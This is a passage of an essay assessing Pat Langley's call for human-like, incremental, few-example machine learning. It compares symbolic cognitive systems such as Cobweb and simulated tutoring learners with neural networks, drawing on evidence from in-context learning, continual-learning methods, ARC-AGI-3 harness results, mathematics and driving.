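The most direct evidence on how quickly these systems learn comes from school mathematics. In *Decomposed Inductive Procedure Learning*, Daniel Weitekamp and colleagues trained several programs on two computer tutors, one for adding and multiplying fractions and the other for adding three-digit numbers in columns. They counted how many problems each program needed before its average error fell below 10 per cent.

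| Learner | Fractions | Column addition |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, trial and error only | did not get there | 30,642 |
| Reinforcement learning with worked examples | 11,315 | 9,496 |
| One decision tree with worked examples | 1,944 | 7,816 |
| Two mechanisms | 17 | 270 |
| Three mechanisms | 20 | 19 |
| People | about 9–14 | no data |

The human figure is approximate, because Weitekamp and colleagues shifted the students' learning curve by six problems to match the initial error rate of the best program. The three-mechanism learner still comes close to the human figure, while the reinforcement learners need hundreds of times as many problems. The third mechanism makes no useful difference in fractions, but it helps in column addition, where separating "where" from "when" lets the program apply one skill to every column.

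By far the largest drop comes between the single decision tree and the two-mechanism learner, which is also where built-in arithmetic enters. The added "how" mechanism explains a worked example by combining functions its designers provided, such as addition and multiplication. The reinforcement learners had no such functions, and in the fractions tutor they had to pick from 2,702 possible actions, most of which consisted of writing a particular number in a particular box. A program that can already add needs far fewer examples to learn when to add, so some of the gain that Weitekamp and colleagues attribute to the division of labour may come from this knowledge. They point out that in similar earlier experiments reinforcement learners had equivalent operations and still needed thousands of attempts. That answers the objection for reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show how the decision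 tree would have done with built-in arithmetic.

### How much do the designers supply?

Critics can fairly say that each of these systems works in a narrow domain, on descriptions that already single out the relevant features.

| System | Features it shows | Weak or missing | What designers supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobweb | Separate concepts, added as cases arrive; fast in regular domains | No composition; existing concepts guide sorting but don't explain a case | Attributes and their values |
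| Prodigy | Separate rules, each from a trace; strong use of knowledge; rules combine in planning | Mostly faster search, rather than new abilities | Complete descriptions of actions |
| SAGE | Relational concepts, refined case by case | Little combining of learned concepts | The relations in each description |
| Meta-interpretive learning | Reusable rules from few examples, guided by known relations | Usually fits a rule to a set of examples together | Known relations and rule templates |
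| Three-mechanism learner | Separate rules that combine over the steps of a problem; about 20 problems to mastery | Tested here only on tutoring tasks | Arithmetic functions; marked inputs in the addition examples |

Cobweb finds the best classes for the attributes it receives, but someone has to choose those attributes, and the choice can change how the program classifies the penguin. Suppose the designer had left out eggs and instead recorded whether an animal spends its time in the air or on the ground. The penguin would then share two values with the mammals and one with the birds. The scores would swap, to 0.587 for joining the mammals and 0.453 for joining the birds, and Cobweb would classify the penguin as a mammal.

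Prodigy has a different difficulty, because its action descriptions already contain everything it needs to solve a problem, given enough time. Weitekamp and colleagues criticise many older cognitive systems on these grounds, though they don't mention Prodigy. They argue that a pupil who could solve every problem without error before the lesson would not count as having learned anything from it. Prodigy's rules can still let it find a plan in seconds when it would otherwise find none, but they are a poor model of a pupil meeting algebra for the first time.

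The tutoring programs are less open to the charge of narrowness than the others. Weitekamp and colleagues report that simulated learners of this kind have mastered dozens of subjects, and that a related system, AI2T, learns from people with no training in how to teach it. Half of those people taught it to do mathematical tasks without error, using between 14 and 21 problems. But these systems learn in tutoring software or something like it, where the steps are distinct and feedback is immediate. Those conditions are very different from those of driving, Langley's other example.

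Cobweb/4V partly answers the complaint about hand-made descriptions because it works directly on pixels. Barari and colleagues attribute the convolutional network's higher final accuracy to the intermediate features it learns, which Cobweb/4V lacks, and they suggest adding something similar. Other researchers take such features from a pretrained neural network. *CobwebTM* (2026) uses Cobweb to sort documents into topics, but its input is the numerical summary of each document that a large pretrained network produces. This avoids choosing attributes by hand, but the attributes come from statistical induction over a very large body of text, the method to which Langley wanted an alternative.

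## Do today's neural networks meet the challenge, and do they need to?

Langley's paper seems to have drawn no published rebuttal, though the recording of his University of Southern California talk ends with a segment titled "Critiques". Those who cite the paper tend to share its research programme. Lian and colleagues, who tested Cobweb against human categorisation, write that Cobweb meets Langley's "gauntlets", a stronger claim than Langley made in 2023 for the systems he presented as role models.

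Lian, Baglodi and MacLellan (2024), in *Incremental and Data-Efficient Concept Formation to Support Masked Word Prediction*, also cite him approvingly. Their program, Cobweb/4L, predicts a missing word from up to ten words on either side. It learned from 5 million examples, about a third of a collection of Sherlock Holmes stories. It then chose the right word from five options more often than BERT, a neural language model from 2018, which had trained on the whole collection. But BERT normally trains on 3.3 billion words, and here it made a single pass through a much smaller text. Five million examples is also far more than the handful Langley has in mind.

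Most of the evidence on neural networks therefore comes from people who were not answering Langley.

### Learning from a few examples

In-context learning is the best evidence that neural networks can learn from few cases. Suppose a user tells a language model that 2 ★ 3 = 7, 4 ★ 1 = 9 and 5 ★ 5 = 15, and asks for 3 ★ 2. The model may well work out that the invented symbol means "double the first number and add the second", and answer 8. The examples are part of the input, so they affect every later calculation in that conversation, but the next conversation starts without them.

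François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), introduced in 2019, tests this kind of learning. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, describes their history in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Language models that answered straight away were still doing badly in March 2026. Scores rose when models reasoned at length before answering, and also with test-time training, which briefly adjusts a network's weights on the examples in the task itself. Test-time training reached 53.5 per cent in 2024. On a harder second version, the winning contest score rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

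Gradient descent can therefore learn something from a handful of examples if the network starts with useful weights. It is less clear how unfamiliar the tasks were. The foundation believes that leading models have trained extensively on similar puzzles. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, used the benchmark's own number code for colours while solving a task, although the prompt had not mentioned it. If so, a model that needs only three examples of a new puzzle has already done much of its learning on a vast number of similar ones.

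*PotARCin* (2026) also questions whether a solver that produces the right grid has a rule it can reuse on closely related grids. It adds that "skill acquisition" in ARC means inference within a task, not learning over a longer period.

### Combining what they know

Critics long held that neural networks could not reliably combine familiar parts in new ways. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni challenged this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (*Nature*, 2023). They taught people and a network made-up words, a few for coloured dots and others for operations such as repeating a dot three times. When given instructions that combined the words in new ways, the people and the network were each right about four times in five.

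The network could do this because Lake and Baroni had trained it on a long series of small invented languages. Words changed meaning from one language to the next, so memorising any one language did not help. But the network still failed at kinds of combination it had not practised, such as sequences longer than those in training.

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that modern networks show the same abilities, including combining ideas, that researchers had taken as evidence that human thought uses symbols. If so, a system that handles new combinations well enough to pass Langley's test of composition has not shown that its knowledge is made of the discrete units he wants.

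### Learning that lasts

Current models are furthest from Langley's standard on incremental learning. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, write that deployed models learn "essentially *nothing*" from experience. LeCun helped pioneer neural networks, so this complaint does not come only from the older school of AI researchers. Companies do update their models, but *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes this as done centrally every few weeks or months, rather than after each conversation.

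Catastrophic forgetting is a large part of the difficulty. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) measured it by teaching a model new facts and then retesting it on questions it could answer before. When training changed all the weights, the score on the old questions fell by 89 per cent. With LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, it fell by 71 per cent. With the paper's own method, it fell by only 11 per cent, and the model learned as much new material.

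That method uses a model with memory layers, which contain a large table of slots and use only a few for any input. Training changes only the slots that the new fact activates strongly and that the original training material seldom used. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, added such a memory to a small existing model. They chose slots by how surprising the text was compared with ordinary text, and found little forgetting.

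The principle is close to one that Barari and colleagues identified in Cobweb, where changing only a few nodes at a time limits interference. But the table is fixed in advance, so the model fills existing slots and never creates a new structure. A loss of 11 per cent also matters if it accumulates. If every batch of facts lowered the old score by the same proportion as the first, five batches would leave it at little more than half its original value.

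*Beyond Static Models* (2026) reviews many such methods and agrees that changing few weights reduces forgetting. But it finds that the most reliable remedy at present is to let the model use earlier data while it trains on new data. A company with an archive can do this fairly easily, but it is a poor match for Langley's learner, which takes one experience at a time and then moves on to the next.

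### Unfamiliar games

Another approach is to keep the weights fixed and let a model take notes. ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, is a good indication of how far this can go. It is a set of small puzzle games on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys and sometimes click on a cell, but receives no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar pictures, and rely on basic notions such as objects and gravity. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

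A player therefore has to learn from its own actions while it plays, use prior knowledge to interpret what happens, and combine what it has learned. The test covers much of Langley's list in half an hour or less.

The score depends on efficiency. For each completed level,

level score = (h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the number a typical successful person took on a first attempt. If people need 10 actions and the model needs 20, it scores 25 per cent for that level. If it needs 100, it scores 1 per cent. Models can earn slightly more than full marks on a level by beating the human figure, and later levels count for more than earlier ones.

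| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best of four models | 0.5% | no figure |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | no comparable figure |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | no figure |

The July figure comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and the September figures come from *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reported the November scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

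The score depends on both how many levels a model finishes and how many actions it takes, so a score of 79 per cent does not mean that the model solved 79 per cent of the games. A model that finished every level with about an eighth more actions than the human baseline would get that score, and so might a more efficient one that left some levels unfinished. Ten people try each game, and the foundation accepts it if at least two of them complete it, so the human standard of 100 per cent does not mean that everyone succeeds.

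A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a different setup, which retains the model's earlier reasoning and compacts it when it grows too long. On the official leaderboard, no leading model had got past the first level of one game. With OpenAI's setup, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

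Constantin credits the harness instead of the model in the headline, which seems too harsh if the September setup worked the same way. Retaining the model's reasoning gives it no hints about the game, and a person who forgot the reasons for every move would also do badly. The foundation has a better case against harnesses that people design for particular games. One of these raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game and left it at 0 on another, so the gain came from human ingenuity that did not carry over.

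Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, closely resembles the approach Langley recommends. It has a model write the rules of a game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and revise it when a prediction fails. The model then uses the program to plan. Although a neural network writes the program, the knowledge in it is explicit, and a person can read and correct it. Schema scored 99 per cent with two Claude models and 95 per cent with GPT-5.6, without changing the models' weights. Those scores are for the public games, which are easier than the private ones. Zeng and colleagues also reran the games with weaker results, using a stronger model or setting, and kept the better score.

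ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a model takes but not how much thinking it does to choose them. GPT-6 Astra's run on the standard setup cost about $26,000, or roughly $470 for each of the 55 games in that set, whereas most of the games take a person a few minutes. The test also doesn't measure what a model learned beforehand or what it might remember afterwards. Langley's critics could fairly cite a high score as good evidence that a model learns quickly in a new setting, but it provides no evidence that the learning lasts until the next day.

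### Mathematics and driving

In mathematics, Langley's first example, AI systems proved major open results in 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol settled the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. The conjecture says that if removing any single line from a network of points and lines never disconnects two points, then one can choose a set of loops so that each line lies on exactly two of them.

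This expertise is well beyond that of most mathematicians, but the model did not acquire it as a pupil would. *ARC-AGI-3* attributes the success of reasoning models to broad coverage of a subject in the training data and an exact way to check answers. Mathematics often has both. A developer can have a model attempt problems, millions of them if necessary, keep the solutions that pass the check, and train the model on the reasoning that produced them.

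Langley claims that human-like learning offers better ways to acquire expertise. In mathematics, this is now hard to maintain if "better" refers to the level reached, but it remains plausible if "better" refers to the number of problems a learner needs. A system can evidently be an expert without being a quick learner. OpenAI was puzzled that a model capable of such proofs did so badly on simple games before it could retain its reasoning.

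Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities. Their developers draw on millions of miles of driving and a great deal of simulation, while a person can usually pass a driving test after tens of hours at the wheel. People need far less driving experience, though they too start with relevant knowledge.

But a company can copy a trained system into every car it owns, whereas each person has to learn from scratch. A million people who each take 50 hours to learn need 50 million hours in total, so for a large fleet, the trained system may need less practice overall. People regain the advantage when conditions change. For example, a driver who moves to a country where people drive on the other side of the road adjusts quickly. Dupoux and colleagues argue that a bigger training set cannot fully solve this problem, because real life keeps changing and producing new cases.

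### Planes and birds

Langley's remark that planes are "terrible imitations of birds" can also serve as an argument against his programme. A plane doesn't need to flap its wings to cross an ocean, and by the same reasoning, a system doesn't need to learn as people do to prove theorems or win unfamiliar games. The results of 2026 make this argument much stronger than it was when Langley presented his paper.

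Langley also noted in 1986 that planes fly less efficiently than birds, and neural networks likewise learn less efficiently than people. BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words, which would take a person about 75 years to read at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, and BERT is small by current standards. This inefficiency matters most where data are scarce, unless a model can transfer what it learned elsewhere.

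Adaptation is a second reason to want more human-like learning. Dupoux and colleagues complain that AI leaves learning to engineers, who collect the data, choose the training method and rebuild the model when circumstances change. They propose a system that learns both by observing and by acting, with a controller that switches between the two. Their diagnosis is close to Langley's. But most of the components they discuss are neural networks, and they don't ask for knowledge in discrete units, so one can agree that machines should learn continually and still reject half of Langley's challenge.

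A scientist who wants to understand the mind needs more from a model than success at a task, and researchers disagree about whether neural networks resemble the human mind. *The New Associationism* (2026) argues that they are a natural model of human learning to consider, because psychology has no well-developed theory of its mechanisms, and asks what would follow if the model proved useful. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, takes the opposite view in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms, and proposes studying it with methods that psychologists developed for babies and animals. If she is right, better performance alone will not explain how people learn, and Langley's programme will still have a scientific purpose even if it is no longer needed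 for practical ones.

### Does pretraining replace evolution and childhood?

Defenders of neural networks can answer the complaint about data by arguing that pretraining, the long initial training on a large body of text, does for a network what evolution and childhood do for a person. If so, the fair comparison is between an adult learning a new rule and a pretrained model learning one in context, and the model does well on that comparison.

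Evidence from mice supports the idea that learning speed depends heavily on the preparation a learner brings to a task. Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, describe experiments in which mice had to choose between two options. The mice typically needed 10,000 trials and were still right only about 67 per cent of the time. In a burrow-like maze with 63 junctions, mice found an efficient route to a reward after about ten rewards. They learned roughly a thousand times faster when the task suited them. It is therefore risky to infer, as Langley does, that people learn quickly mainly because of how they process each experience.

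However, the comparison between pretraining and evolution is weaker than it looks. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information and contains no algebra, so evolution must have given people the ability to learn school subjects, not knowledge of them. Pretraining gives a network both, partly through many worked solutions to school problems. If pretraining also stands for childhood, the comparison should include what children learn from, and they need far less language than networks do.

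*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* took a middle position in 2016. It argued for systems that learn how to learn instead of starting from scratch, but that need as little training data as people do. In their reply to commentators, Tenenbaum, Gershman and their co-authors reported wide support for the ingredients they had proposed, but disagreement over whether those ingredients are innate or learned.

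Evolution also produced a learner that keeps learning, whereas a model's weights are usually fixed after pretraining. Dupoux and colleagues propose separating the timescales of evolution and a lifetime. An outer process, like evolution, adjusts the system's starting state and the controller that directs its learning. In an inner process, like a lifetime, the system learns from its surroundings. The outer process favours starting points that lead to good behaviour by the end of the inner one. Ordinary pretraining rewards a network for predicting text, which encourages it to learn from earlier parts of a document but does not reward it for learning anything that lasts.
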